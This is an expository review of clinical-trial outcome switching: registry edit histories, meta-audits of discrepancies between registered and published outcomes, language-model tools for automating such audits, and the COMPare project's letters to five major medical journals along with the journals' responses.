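A trial that runs in several countries may have entries in several registries. By November 2010 the WHO's search portal combined more than 123,500 records from 12 registries, and Zarin and colleagues said overlap and poor coordination made it hard to tell how many separate trials there were. If two entries for one trial list different primary outcomes, the sponsor can cite the one that suits its article. The same problem arises when the registry entry sets the primary outcome at six months and the protocol sets it at twelve.

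The field for secondary identification numbers is partly meant to connect such records, but it works only if the sponsor fills it in. A sceptical reader should look for every record of a trial and give most weight to the earliest version that predates the data. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* that the WHO portal doesn't always show earlier versions or the stage of the trial at which a change was made, so the reader has to go to the original registry.

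### Reading the version history

Sponsors can edit an entry at any time and are supposed to keep it current. ClinicalTrials.gov saves every version with its date and links to the earlier ones from the current page. In Ying and colleagues' study of automated checking, the median trial had 11 versions. Most edits are routine, such as a new clinic or contact, which makes the important ones easy to miss.

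*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) compares the primary outcomes in four versions of each trial's registry entry: the first after the trial started, the last before it was completed, the last before the article came out, and the current one. Readers can copy this method. The study covered 1,746 randomised trials with published results that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017.

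Investigators changed the primary outcome after the start in 393 trials (23%). In 142 (8%) the change was major, meaning that they added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped it with a secondary one. Minor changes included a new time point or a different way of scoring. Investigators made changes between the start and completion in 10% of trials, between completion and publication in 9%, and after publication in 8%. An edit after publication can make the registry entry match the article.

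Holst and colleagues also read the articles for a random sample of 292 trials to see how often the current registry entry hides a change. In 41 of these (14%), the primary outcome had changed but the article matched the current entry, so anyone who checked only that entry would have missed the change. The change was major in 13 of the 41. When trials whose articles differed from the current entry are included, the primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 of the 292 (55%). Two of those 161 articles mentioned a change.

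Holst and colleagues did not count changes to the analysis, such as which patients to include or how to handle missing data, so even their 55% misses some changes. It also includes edits that only added detail, so the 23% with major changes at any stage is a safer guide to how many trials deserve a closer look.

Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, in *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, covered far more trials by using an AI model to compare the versions. Among 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs that began between 2008 and 2022, the model found meaningful changes to primary outcomes in 40.7%, and that share fell over the years. The exact figure is uncertain because the model was good at spotting added outcomes but noticeably worse at spotting modified ones, which made up most of the total.

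Both studies found more edits in trials with industry funding. The figures were 48% against 33% in the American data, and 47% against 14% in the German data, which compared company sponsors with all others. Holst and colleagues suggest that companies may simply keep their entries more up to date, rather than switch outcomes more often. If a university team changes its outcome but never edits the entry, the registry history doesn't show the change. When Holst and colleagues compared articles with the current entries, they found no significant difference between industry and other sponsors.

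A registry entry can also show no changes because investigators registered the trial late. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, which looked at trials in leading medical journals, found major changes in 20 of 31 entries registered before recruitment began, but in only 11 of 118 registered afterward. Investigators who register late have already made some of their changes, which no registry recorded.

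Reviewers seldom read these histories, partly because doing so by hand is slow. The automated method of Ying, Ninan and colleagues caught 97% of the changes that human raters had found and cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. At that price, expense is now a weak reason for journals and registries not to check.

### When a change is legitimate

Some changes improve a trial. For example, investigators might stop repeating a scan that proves too painful for patients, or start measuring a danger that another study has revealed. A rule against all amendments would prevent these improvements and push sponsors towards vague entries that never need amending.

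Timing is the best guide to whether a change is harmless or suspicious. While a trial is blinded, investigators can see the scores of all patients together but not which treatment each patient received. They might find that the scores are badly skewed and choose a median instead of a mean, without knowing which choice favours the drug. Zarin and colleagues report that some people would therefore leave the method of aggregation open until this stage. The argument is reasonable for a well-blinded trial. It is weaker if side effects reveal who received the drug, and it does not apply to a trial in which everyone knows who is taking what.

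An outsider can check such a change only if the sponsor records it in the registry when it happens, gives the reason, and states whether anyone choosing the new outcome had seen results by treatment group. The article has to include the same information. Practice can be better than in the German sample. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changed primary outcomes in 19 of 87 registry entries, with justifications in the publications for 8 of the 19.

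A stated reason for changing an outcome does not show whether the sponsor had already seen the results. One of the two German articles that disclosed a change explained that the new outcome was a "more sensitive and direct measurement". That may well be true, but a sponsor could say the same after seeing the original outcome fail. None of the 20 fields records when anyone first saw the results by group. Holst and colleagues also did not have the dates when investigators closed their datasets, so they could not tell how many of the changes made after completion came before anyone knew the results. A field for the date of unblinding would let readers sort many of these cases without guessing at motives.

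## How often published outcomes differ from registered ones

Dozens of published audits have compared registry entries with the journal articles that doctors read. On average, the primary outcome in the article differs from the planned one in about a third of studies, and authors rarely disclose the change. Auditors use different rules, so this average needs careful interpretation.

### How an audit works

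Some auditors start from published articles and look for the registry entries, while others start from a registry and look for the articles. Mathieu and colleagues took the first approach in a 2009 audit that later ones copied. They collected 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from journals indexed in 2008, and had to exclude more than half. They found no registration for 89 trials. Another 45 were registered only after the trial ended, 39 had a missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry, and three had both of these problems. The count therefore left out the worst-registered trials and covered only the 147 with adequate registration, of which 46 (31%) had a different primary outcome in the article.

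Next, auditors choose whether to take the plan from the registry entry as it stood when enrolment began, the current entry, or a full protocol.

Comparing registered and published outcomes also requires a rule for deciding when two descriptions match. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) used a collection of outcome pairs that a human annotator had labelled after consulting experts. The annotator accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for a planned measure of HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, but rejected "systolic BP" as a match for a planned outcome of "blood pressure" because systolic pressure is only part of blood pressure.

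Most auditors then sort the mismatches into the categories that Chan and colleagues used for the Danish protocols, plus one for changes in timing. They disagree about which mismatches are serious. Shang and colleagues, who audited gastroenterology and liver trials, counted a different time point as a major discrepancy, whereas Holst and colleagues called it minor. Shang and colleagues found discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (26.7%), but the rate would be roughly 15% without the 32 that were differences in timing.

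Usually two people judge each trial independently, and auditors often report how well the two agree as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Shang and colleagues reached 0.87, which is very good. But a high kappa only shows that the raters applied their rule consistently, and another team with a different rule could still get a different total.

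### What the audits found

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 audits, including the one from 2009. The median audit found a changed primary outcome in 31% of trials, and the middle half of the audits ranged from 17% to 45%. The lowest rate was zero, in an audit of 66 trials, and the highest was 100%, in an audit that could check only one trial.

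A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023), pooled 70 audits covering 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% had a changed primary outcome. It includes nearly all the audits in the first review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. The *prediction interval*, the range in which a new audit's result would probably fall, ran from 10% to 68%. The average is fairly well established, but it is a poor guide to the rate in any particular field.

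Most audits cover one specialty or a few leading journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) used a random sample from nearly 30,000 articles and found a rate close to the average. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found a lower rate in cancer trials. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (Pool, Ruiz del Portal Luyten and colleagues, 2024) found a higher rate in malaria trials registered between 2010 and 2020.

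Two recent audits examined studies other than randomised trials. *The BMJ*'s *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* covered studies that compare patients who received different treatments, which the researchers did not assign. All the studies had been registered within a month of starting. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (Nguyen, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examined interrupted time series, which follow a measure such as monthly infections before and after a change in policy or practice. It compared the results with peer-reviewed protocols instead of registry entries, and counted changes to any outcome.

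| Audit | Studies | Share with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | Randomised trials in three specialties | 46 of 147 (31%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Random sample of randomised trials | 130 of 389 (33%) |
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | Cancer trials | 39 of 216 (18%) |
| Shang and colleagues | Gastroenterology and liver trials | 76 of 285 (27%) |
| Pool and colleagues | Articles on malaria trials | 222 of 466 (48%) |
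| *The BMJ*'s cohort audit | Registered cohort studies | 60 of 124 (48%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Interrupted time series, any outcome | 31 of 42 (74%) |

Secondary outcomes change even more often. Pool and colleagues found discrepancies in 73% of articles, and the TARG group's pooled estimate was 50% to 75% of studies.

Very few authors tell readers that they changed an outcome. None of the 76 gastroenterology articles explained the change, and only two of the 60 cohort studies did. The TARG group estimated that between 4% and 19% of studies with a changed outcome disclose the change. Nguyen and colleagues found a higher rate, with authors justifying 28% of the discrepancies, perhaps because researchers who have published a full protocol expect others to read it.

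### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The measured rate of outcome switching depends heavily on which changes are counted, so the table does not show that cancer researchers behave best. Of the 292 German trials that Holst and colleagues examined, 18% changed their primary outcome if we compare the article with the latest registry entry and count only major changes. Including minor changes raises the rate to 41%. If we also count changes made earlier in the registry history, these rates rise to the 23% and 55% reported in the previous section. The highest rate for these trials is therefore three times the lowest.

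The choice of registry version also seems to matter across audits. In the review by Jones and colleagues, the median discrepancy rate was 41% in the six audits that reported results for trials registered before enrolment and used the outcomes registered at that stage. It was 26% in the 18 audits that used the current registry entry. Jones and colleagues infer that investigators often edit the entry to fit the article, and Holst and colleagues later observed such edits directly. The TARG group found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

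Auditors also differ in how they treat vague registry entries. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* put trials in a separate category if the registered outcome was merely less precise than the published one. Other auditors exclude such trials or count them as mismatches. Using a separate category lets a sponsor avoid a finding of outcome switching by registering a vague outcome, but counting every added detail as a switch penalises authors for being clearer.

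One audit in the 2015 review, which covered pain trials, found that the published time point differed from the registered one in 38 of 79 trials, while Mathieu and colleagues found such a difference in only 4 of 147. Time points may change more often in pain trials, but the auditors of those trials may also have been stricter.

The unit of counting also varies. Pool and colleagues counted articles, and one malaria trial may produce several. A later article that reports only a secondary question may appear to have dropped the primary outcome. Nguyen and colleagues counted a study if any of its outcomes had changed, so a study with many outcomes had more chances to be counted.

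For the same reasons, it is hard to tell whether outcome switching is becoming more or less common. An earlier gastroenterology audit found changes in 14% of trials, about half the rate that Shang and colleagues found. But it covered only high-ranking journals and, according to Jones and colleagues, did not use the outcomes registered before enrolment. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

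### Which way the changes point

If changes to outcomes came only from carelessness, they should help the authors' case about as often as they hurt it. Eight of the audits in the 2015 review tried to test this by checking whether each change gave the article a significant primary outcome or removed a non-significant one. In the median audit, 50% of the changes favoured significant results, which looks consistent with carelessness.

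The 50% of changes not found to favour statistical significance did not all go against it, because in many cases the auditors couldn't tell. Mathieu and colleagues could judge only 23 of their 46 changed trials, and 19 of those favoured significance, which is 83% of the trials they could judge but only 41% of all the changed ones. The true figure depends on the 23 they could not judge. If the original outcome was never published, nobody outside the trial knows whether it was significant, but the Danish investigators who explained such omissions often said that it wasn't.

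Other audits mostly find that changes favour significant results. *The BMJ*'s cohort audit could assess this in 57 studies, and the changes favoured significant results in 44 of them (77%). Prieto and colleagues cite an audit of leading journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies with known p-values (66%) favoured significant results. The TARG group's pooled estimate from 24 audits was 49% to 66%. The lower end is compatible with no bias towards significance, though this figure too may include changes that nobody could classify.

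Shang and colleagues report 57% (32 of 56 trials), but their figure is weaker evidence because their method builds in part of the conclusion. They assumed that an omitted outcome might well have been non-significant, since authors tend to publish significant results.

Some findings don't fit the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear link between whether a result favoured the policy under study and whether it was reported in full (odds ratio 1.06, uncertainty range 0.74 to 1.53). In the TARG review, studies with a changed outcome were no more likely than others to contain significant results, and possibly a little less likely. The TARG comparison is a poor test, though, because trials that succeed on their planned outcome have no reason to switch, so those that switch probably include more failures. Even if switching gave many of these failed trials a significant result, the group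 could still be no more likely than other studies to have one.

Chen and colleagues found that trials that had changed a primary outcome also reported treatment effects 16% larger than trials that hadn't. Switching may have caused some of this difference, since choosing the best of several results tends to select an exaggerated one. But these trials may also be less rigorous in other ways that inflate effects, and a comparison between different trials can't separate the two causes.

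The audits probably undercount biased switching. They usually exclude trials with no registration or a vague entry, where a sponsor has the most freedom. They can also miss changes hidden by late registration or a later edit to the entry. Most audits of outcomes also ignore changes in the analysis, although the TARG group estimated that 19% to 52% of studies depart from their planned analysis.

Many mismatches are harmless. Investigators may have reworded an outcome, or amended the protocol properly and forgotten to update the registry. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare articles with protocols, which trial teams are more likely to keep current. Pool and colleagues chose not to judge the reasons for any change, and withheld the list of discrepant articles to protect the researchers' reputations. The COMPare project instead wrote to the journals about each misreported trial.

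So a mismatch is a good reason to ask the authors what happened, but on its own it is weak evidence of misconduct. The tendency for changes to favour statistically significant results shows up only across many trials.

### Industry and other funders

Most audits of published articles do not find that companies switch outcomes more than universities do, and some find that companies switch less. Nine audits in the 2015 review compared funders. Eight found no significant difference, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials. With more data, the TARG group found that industry-funded studies were between 9% and 39% less likely to have a discrepancy. In the cancer audit, the odds of switching in trials with for-profit funding were about a fifth of those in other trials, after adjustment for other factors.

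The gastroenterology figures fit this pattern, although Shang and colleagues report no association with funding. They found changes in 18 of 94 industry-funded trials (19%) and 40 of 128 non-profit ones (31%). Their test compared each group with only 11 trials of mixed funding, so it had little chance of detecting a difference. Comparing the two larger groups directly gives a borderline result.

Studies of edits within the registry find the opposite, as the German and American figures did. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* checked diabetes trials by hand and found that the odds of a significant change to the primary outcome were 1.76 times as high with industry funding, and 2.63 times as high for changes made after the study had finished. Here too, companies may only be keeping their entries more current. An up-to-date entry would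 match the article, which could explain part of industry's better record in audits that use current entries.

Companies may well keep to their plans more closely than other sponsors, since they have staff to handle this and a regulator will often read the protocol. But that doesn't make their trials unbiased. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that industry-funded trials were more likely to report a significant primary outcome. These trials may be designed in ways that favor the treatment, which an audit of outcomes can't detect, or companies may be better at picking treatments that work.

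### Automated audits

Human audits are slow, and the median audit in the 2015 review covered only 65 trials. The first attempts to automate them saved only part of the work. *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories* describes a script that downloads every version of an entry and flags any change to the outcomes, even a corrected typo or an extra space, so a person still has to decide which changes matter.

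Language models can take on some of that judgement. Ajdovec and colleagues asked small, freely available models whether pairs of planned and reported outcomes matched. A majority vote of three models was right 90% of the time, but 79% of the pairs did not match, so always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. About a quarter of the pairs that the models called a match were not. Older models trained specifically for the task did better. When the researchers asked for explanations, about one in ten contained invented material.

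Ying and colleagues got much better results with larger models and a more careful method. For each of 150 trials, they compared the latest registry entry, which included the posted results, with the last entry from before the trial began. Their program broke each outcome into elements, such as the instrument and the cut-off, paired the outcomes across the two versions, and compared each pair element by element. Three models voted on the answers. The program paired 99% of the outcomes correctly and found 96% of the removed outcomes, 98% of the added ones, and every switch between primary and secondary status. About 95% of the changes it flagged were real.

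These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance. The human raters saw one model's answers while judging, which could have swayed them. The task was also easier than a full audit, because ClinicalTrials.gov lists outcomes in separate fields, whereas in a journal article the definition of one outcome may be spread across the methods, tables and figures.

*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for that harder comparison. The user uploads an article, supplies the registration, and chooses what to check, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. The software finds the most relevant passages in both documents. A language model then reports a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence for each item, with quotations that the user can verify. It handles each item separately so that an error on one doesn't influence the next.

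RegCheck has no formal accuracy figures yet. Its developers have the impression that it is generally very accurate and often finds deviations they had missed. Accuracy is hard to measure because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation. The developers therefore plan to test whether the tool agrees with human raters as well as the raters agree with each other, and to try it on artificial documents with planted inconsistencies.

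Models have done worse when asked to judge the quality of reporting. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), the best models reached a kappa of 0.28 against expert consensus. They were good at recognising items that met the guideline but poor at spotting those that didn't, which are the ones an auditor needs to find. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, so current performance is probably better.

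The program that Ying and colleagues built took 96 seconds and cost about $0.30 per trial with GPT-4o, while a person needed about 27 minutes just to check its answers. At those rates, screening 6,314 studies, the number in the TARG group's sample, would cost about $1,900 with the program or take one person about 2,800 hours. Journals could check every submission instead of leaving researchers to sample a few hundred articles years later, and authors could find their own undeclared changes before submitting.

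People would still have to decide whether a flagged change was justified, and editors would have to act on it. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years. Giving reviewers that information may not be enough, since the TARG group describes a trial in which sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce the discrepancies.

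## The COMPare audit and how journals responded

Most audits of outcome switching report the percentage of trials that had a mismatch, usually without naming them, and the articles stay uncorrected. In 2015 Ben Goldacre, a doctor who also writes about the misuse of science, and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tried to get misreported articles corrected soon after publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the project, which audited new trials and tested what their journals would do about the errors.

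### How the team judged a trial

The team chose five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. CONSORT publicly listed all five as endorsers of its guideline, so the team could hold them to a rule they appeared to have accepted. The 2010 version, then in force, required authors to define their planned outcomes completely and report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons".

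COMPare covered every trial that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry that predated the trial. If neither existed, the trial had no pre-specified outcomes, and the team treated every outcome in the article as new.

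The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for each planned outcome. An outcome counted as correctly reported if its result was there or if the authors disclosed that they had changed it. The team did not judge whether the reason for a change was good. According to COMPare's *FAQ*, the team also excluded from the count any outcome that the authors said they would publish elsewhere.

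Five unpaid medical students did the first round of coding. A second researcher checked each trial, and a senior clinician then repeated the whole extraction. Assessing each trial took one to seven hours.

For every misreported trial, the team sent the journal a letter using a standard template, within the journal's word limit and deadline (two weeks after publication at *The Lancet*, three at *NEJM*). Each letter stated that the article had misreported its outcomes and did not speculate about motives or harm to patients. The team also put all its coding sheets online, where authors and editors could check them for mistakes.

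### What the audit found

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. Journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 26 of 36 (72%) | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
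| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 111 (70%) | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 141 of 218 (65%) | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 190 of 404 (47%) | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The samples from *The BMJ* and *Annals* are too small to rank those journals against the others. *The BMJ*'s 25% is one outcome out of four, across three trials.

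*NEJM* had enough trials in the audit for its results to be informative. It did best on primary outcomes but second worst on secondary ones. This may be partly because its trials had about 18 planned secondary outcomes each, compared with 9 in the other four journals. *NEJM* publishes protocols with its articles, and the team found a public pre-trial protocol for 19 of its 22 trials, but for only 10 of the other 45. If protocols list more outcomes than registry entries do, the auditors had more outcomes to check in *NEJM* trials and could mark more as missing.

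The 87% also makes reporting look worse than it was, because the average trial had planned nearly 14 outcomes and a single undeclared omission or addition was enough to trigger a letter. Only 13 trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome. Other audits found a rate of about a third, but they usually count newly added primary outcomes as well.

### How each journal responded

*The BMJ* posted both letters online immediately. It also issued a 149-word correction to REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression. This was the only formal correction of outcomes that any journal made to the 58 trials. *The BMJ* did not correct its other misreported trial, though Goldacre and colleagues consider the misreporting in the two trials similar. They disclose that two of them had worked with *The BMJ* on a transparency campaign.

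*The Lancet* printed 16 of COMPare's 20 letters, mostly with replies from the trials' authors. Publication took an average of 150 days, although readers had only two weeks to write in about an article. The editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported, even when COMPare asked them directly.

*Annals* accepted all five letters as online comments, which only registered users could read. In December 2015 its editors published an unsigned 850-word critique of COMPare. They also posted the same notice under four of the five comments, warning readers not to rely on the project's assessments and adding that the comments did not merit a response. After that, no author replied to the substance of the comments. The editors later said they had not meant to discourage replies.

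*JAMA* announced halfway through the project that it would publish none of the letters, because they were repetitive and gave too little detail about specific outcomes. The criticism was fair, since the letters followed a template. The team rewrote its later letters to list every misreported outcome, but *JAMA* didn't publish those either.

*NEJM* also rejected every letter. In emails that Goldacre and colleagues later made public, deputy editor Dan Longo wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". He added that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry entry. Three deputy editors later sent identical replies to four more letters, saying they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that required a correction.

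*NEJM* did address the details of one trial, ASTRAL-1, which tested a drug combination for hepatitis C. In a document they gave to journalists rather than to COMPare, the editors said COMPare had made six errors in assessing the trial. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six claims. One planned outcome was whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the article had reported this, but the result they cited came from the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment.

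### Which objections hold

The editors of *Annals* complained that registry entries are often "outdated, vague or erroneous", and said that they relied mainly on protocols. They were right about the entries, most of which leave important details unspecified. But COMPare also preferred protocols, and it could find no public protocol from before the start of any of the five *Annals* trials. When the team asked for one protocol that a trial's article had described as available on request, the company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the article's statement about availability. The editors may have checked these trials carefully against private documents, but readers could not repeat the check.

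Vague registry entries forced COMPare to make judgement calls. One *Annals* trial, of moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes, had registered "glycaemic control" as a primary outcome. COMPare took this to mean HbA1c, the test of long-term blood sugar, so it credited the article with reporting one planned outcome, though only as a secondary one. The editors called this assumption erroneous because the authors had defined the term differently. In his reply, *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching*, Goldacre (2016) says that this reading gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. He adds that HbA1c showed no significant change, whereas fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, which the article presented as primary outcomes, both did. The pre-trial entry mentioned neither. The authors may always have intended those measures, but such a vague entry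 can't show it. Goldacre suggests that articles should tell readers when the original plan was inadequate, which seems right.

A second objection was that plans can be wrong. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification is important but that "it is not an altar at which to worship". A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed* (2016), who had worked on trials for 20 years, asked whether Goldacre would have objected to Alexander Fleming reporting the unplanned discovery of penicillin. Neither point applies to COMPare's rule, which allowed any change or addition that the authors declared. Such a declaration can be short. In its own paper, the COMPare team added two outcomes that were not in its protocol: the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the number with a public pre-trial protocol. The team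 declared these additions in two sentences and gave a reason for each.

The editors had a better point about timing. In a trial of treatments for neck pain, the registry entry listed assessments at 3, 6 and 12 months. A protocol published more than a year after the trial began, but two years before the results, named 12 months as the primary time point, and the article used that time point. COMPare marked this as incorrect because the protocol came after the start of the trial. The marking was right under CONSORT, since the article did not declare a change. But COMPare's scoring treats a choice made public two years before the results the same as one made after the analysis, although the earlier choice is much less suspicious.

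PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, made a similar defence. Its detailed analysis plan had been published before anyone unblinded the data. But COMPare found conflicting sets of outcomes in the trial's registry entries and protocol, which weakens this defence because a plan fixed before unblinding protects against cherry-picking only if it is clear which plan counts.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* also said that they lacked the space to report every outcome. Across the five journals, the articles left out 367 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without declaring them, so on the whole they had space but used it for other outcomes. The journals differed, though. *The Lancet*'s articles left out 76 planned secondary outcomes and added 192 new ones, so lack of space can't explain its omissions. *NEJM*'s left out 214 and added 63, so lack of space may explain some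 of its omissions. But COMPare accepted results in an online appendix, where space is not scarce, and any article has room for a sentence listing the omitted outcomes.

The most serious objection was that the discrepancies did not affect the main findings. This was probably true for many trials. The ASTRAL-1 article reported a planned primary outcome, the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects, as a secondary one. But it still gave the result, one patient out of 624, so the change hid nothing alarming. Some omissions are harder to dismiss. An *NEJM* article on cabozantinib, a drug for kidney cancer, reported 4 of 10 planned outcomes and declared only two of the six omissions. The missing results included patients' anxiety and depression at six months.

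Goldacre and colleagues reply that CONSORT makes no exception for changes that leave the conclusion intact, and that tolerating harmless switches helps hide those meant to mislead. Editors may also be unable to judge which discrepancies matter if the journal never received the results for the dropped outcomes.

Some of the changes may come from the journals. Longo wrote that *NEJM* will "add the data as appropriate" on the judgement of reviewers and editors, and the *Annals* editors said they sometimes require authors to improve on the planned methods. *Annals* says it asks authors to label such additions as unplanned, yet COMPare found a label on only 6% of the new outcomes in its trials. Auditors who find an undeclared outcome therefore can't assume that the sponsor or the investigators chose it.

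### How reliable the coding was

Authors and editors had a strong motive to find mistakes in COMPare's public coding sheets. Goldacre and colleagues accept that they were wrong about two of the 756 discrepancies they identified. In both cases the article did report the result, but in running text and in different words from the plan, and in one case only in the discussion section. The team acknowledged both errors in letters submitted to the journals.

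Two in 756 is an error rate of 0.26%, but the true rate could be higher, because the researchers behind most of the trials never replied in public. The COMPare team also ruled that every error alleged by the editors was unfounded, although it was a party to that dispute. The correspondence and coding sheets are online, so others can check.

COMPare's counting rule is more debatable than its coders' accuracy. COMPare treated each time point as a separate outcome, and so found 21 undeclared secondary outcomes in one *BMJ* trial that had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years. The researchers who ran the trial said that this exaggerated the problem. Their criticism of the totals is fair, since measurements of the same patients a few months apart are far from independent, and the average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial would be lower if repeated measurements were counted once.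 But choosing among time points is one of the easiest ways to find a favourable result, so an audit that ignored them would miss a lot of outcome switching.

### What the trialists said

In a second paper from the project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the trial authors' replies. Twenty teams responded to the 23 published letters, 16 of them in *The Lancet*. Nearly all the replies contained statements about outcome reporting that were wrong or contradicted CONSORT.

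Some authors thought they did not need to declare changes to outcomes as long as the outcomes were fixed before unblinding. Others cited protocols that nobody outside the trial could read. One team wrongly said that registries often lack room for secondary outcomes. Another said the word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but the same article included 16 undeclared new outcomes.

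Some authors avoided the question in their replies. They wrote about how hard trials are to run, or said they had no vested interest in the result. One team said that COMPare had no funding and that the journals did not seem keen to publish its letters.

Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or further mistakes. The REEACT investigators were among the more candid, and accepted that by the rules they had not been "entirely transparent". Three teams apologised for failing to update the registry entry to match the article, but that would only have hidden the switch.

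Goldacre and colleagues do not claim to know how many of these statements were honest. They suggest that authors may not have understood the rules or may have been defending their reputations. They also suggest a mixture of the two, in which researchers don't want to learn the rules because they expect to face only one round of criticism. That expectation was reasonable, since COMPare wrote back to correct the errors in the replies and only two of its follow-up letters appeared in print, both in *The Lancet*.

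### What has changed since

In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with every trial. It told journalists that it had planned this before COMPare raised its concerns. The change answers the criticism that outsiders couldn't repeat the editors' checks, at least if the published protocol includes the original version.

CONSORT has also changed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tells authors to report important changes made after a trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified", with reasons. The old rule on outcomes did not mention analyses. Authors must now also say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. The old rule covered "any" change to outcomes, so the word "important" may weaken the new one slightly, because an editor could decide that dropping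 a minor secondary outcome does not qualify. However, a separate item calls for results on every primary and secondary outcome.

The guidance now also covers the dispute over timing. In *10. Changes to trial protocol*, the EQUATOR Network, which promotes CONSORT and similar guidelines, asks authors to say when they made each change, because changes before and after unblinding carry different risks of bias. Its first model example is a two-sentence explanation from a trial with fewer deaths than expected. The safety board noticed this while the data were still masked, and the trial's leaders added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions.

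None of this obliges a journal to enforce the rule. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials that found 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in other journals. They add that this can't prove endorsement was the cause. Journals that care about reporting may be more likely to endorse. Goldacre and colleagues had proposed that CONSORT distinguish journals that endorse the guideline in spirit from those that enforce it, or remove some journals from its list.

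Audits of other journals, including the gastroenterology audit by Shang and colleagues, show little sign that disclosure has improved. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* compared 102 registered primary outcomes with the published versions and found 45 discrepancies, none of which the trial authors had justified. These studies predate the 2025 guideline and mostly concern other journals, so they can't show whether the five journals in COMPare improved. Goldacre and colleagues said in 2019 that they were auditing those five again, which would be a more direct test.

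### Why detection rarely led to correction

COMPare's handful of unpaid students and their supervisors were able to check every trial in five major journals for discrepancies, though it took many hours. But getting the discrepancies corrected depended on the editors who had approved the articles, and the journals published one formal correction for the 58 misreported trials.

Editors had little reason to act on COMPare's letters. Publishing one would draw attention to a lapse in their own checks, and issuing a correction could start a dispute with the authors. Journals that endorse CONSORT face no penalty for breaking it, so editors could ignore the letters without consequence. The journals' registration rule had worked because sponsors had to comply before they could publish. After an article is published, the journal loses most of its leverage because the authors already have what they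 wanted.

This suggests that journals should check for discrepancies before acceptance, when an editor can hold an article until the authors add the missing sentence. Checking then should also take less work, because a journal can ask the authors to explain a possible discrepancy, whereas COMPare had to be almost certain of one before it wrote a letter.

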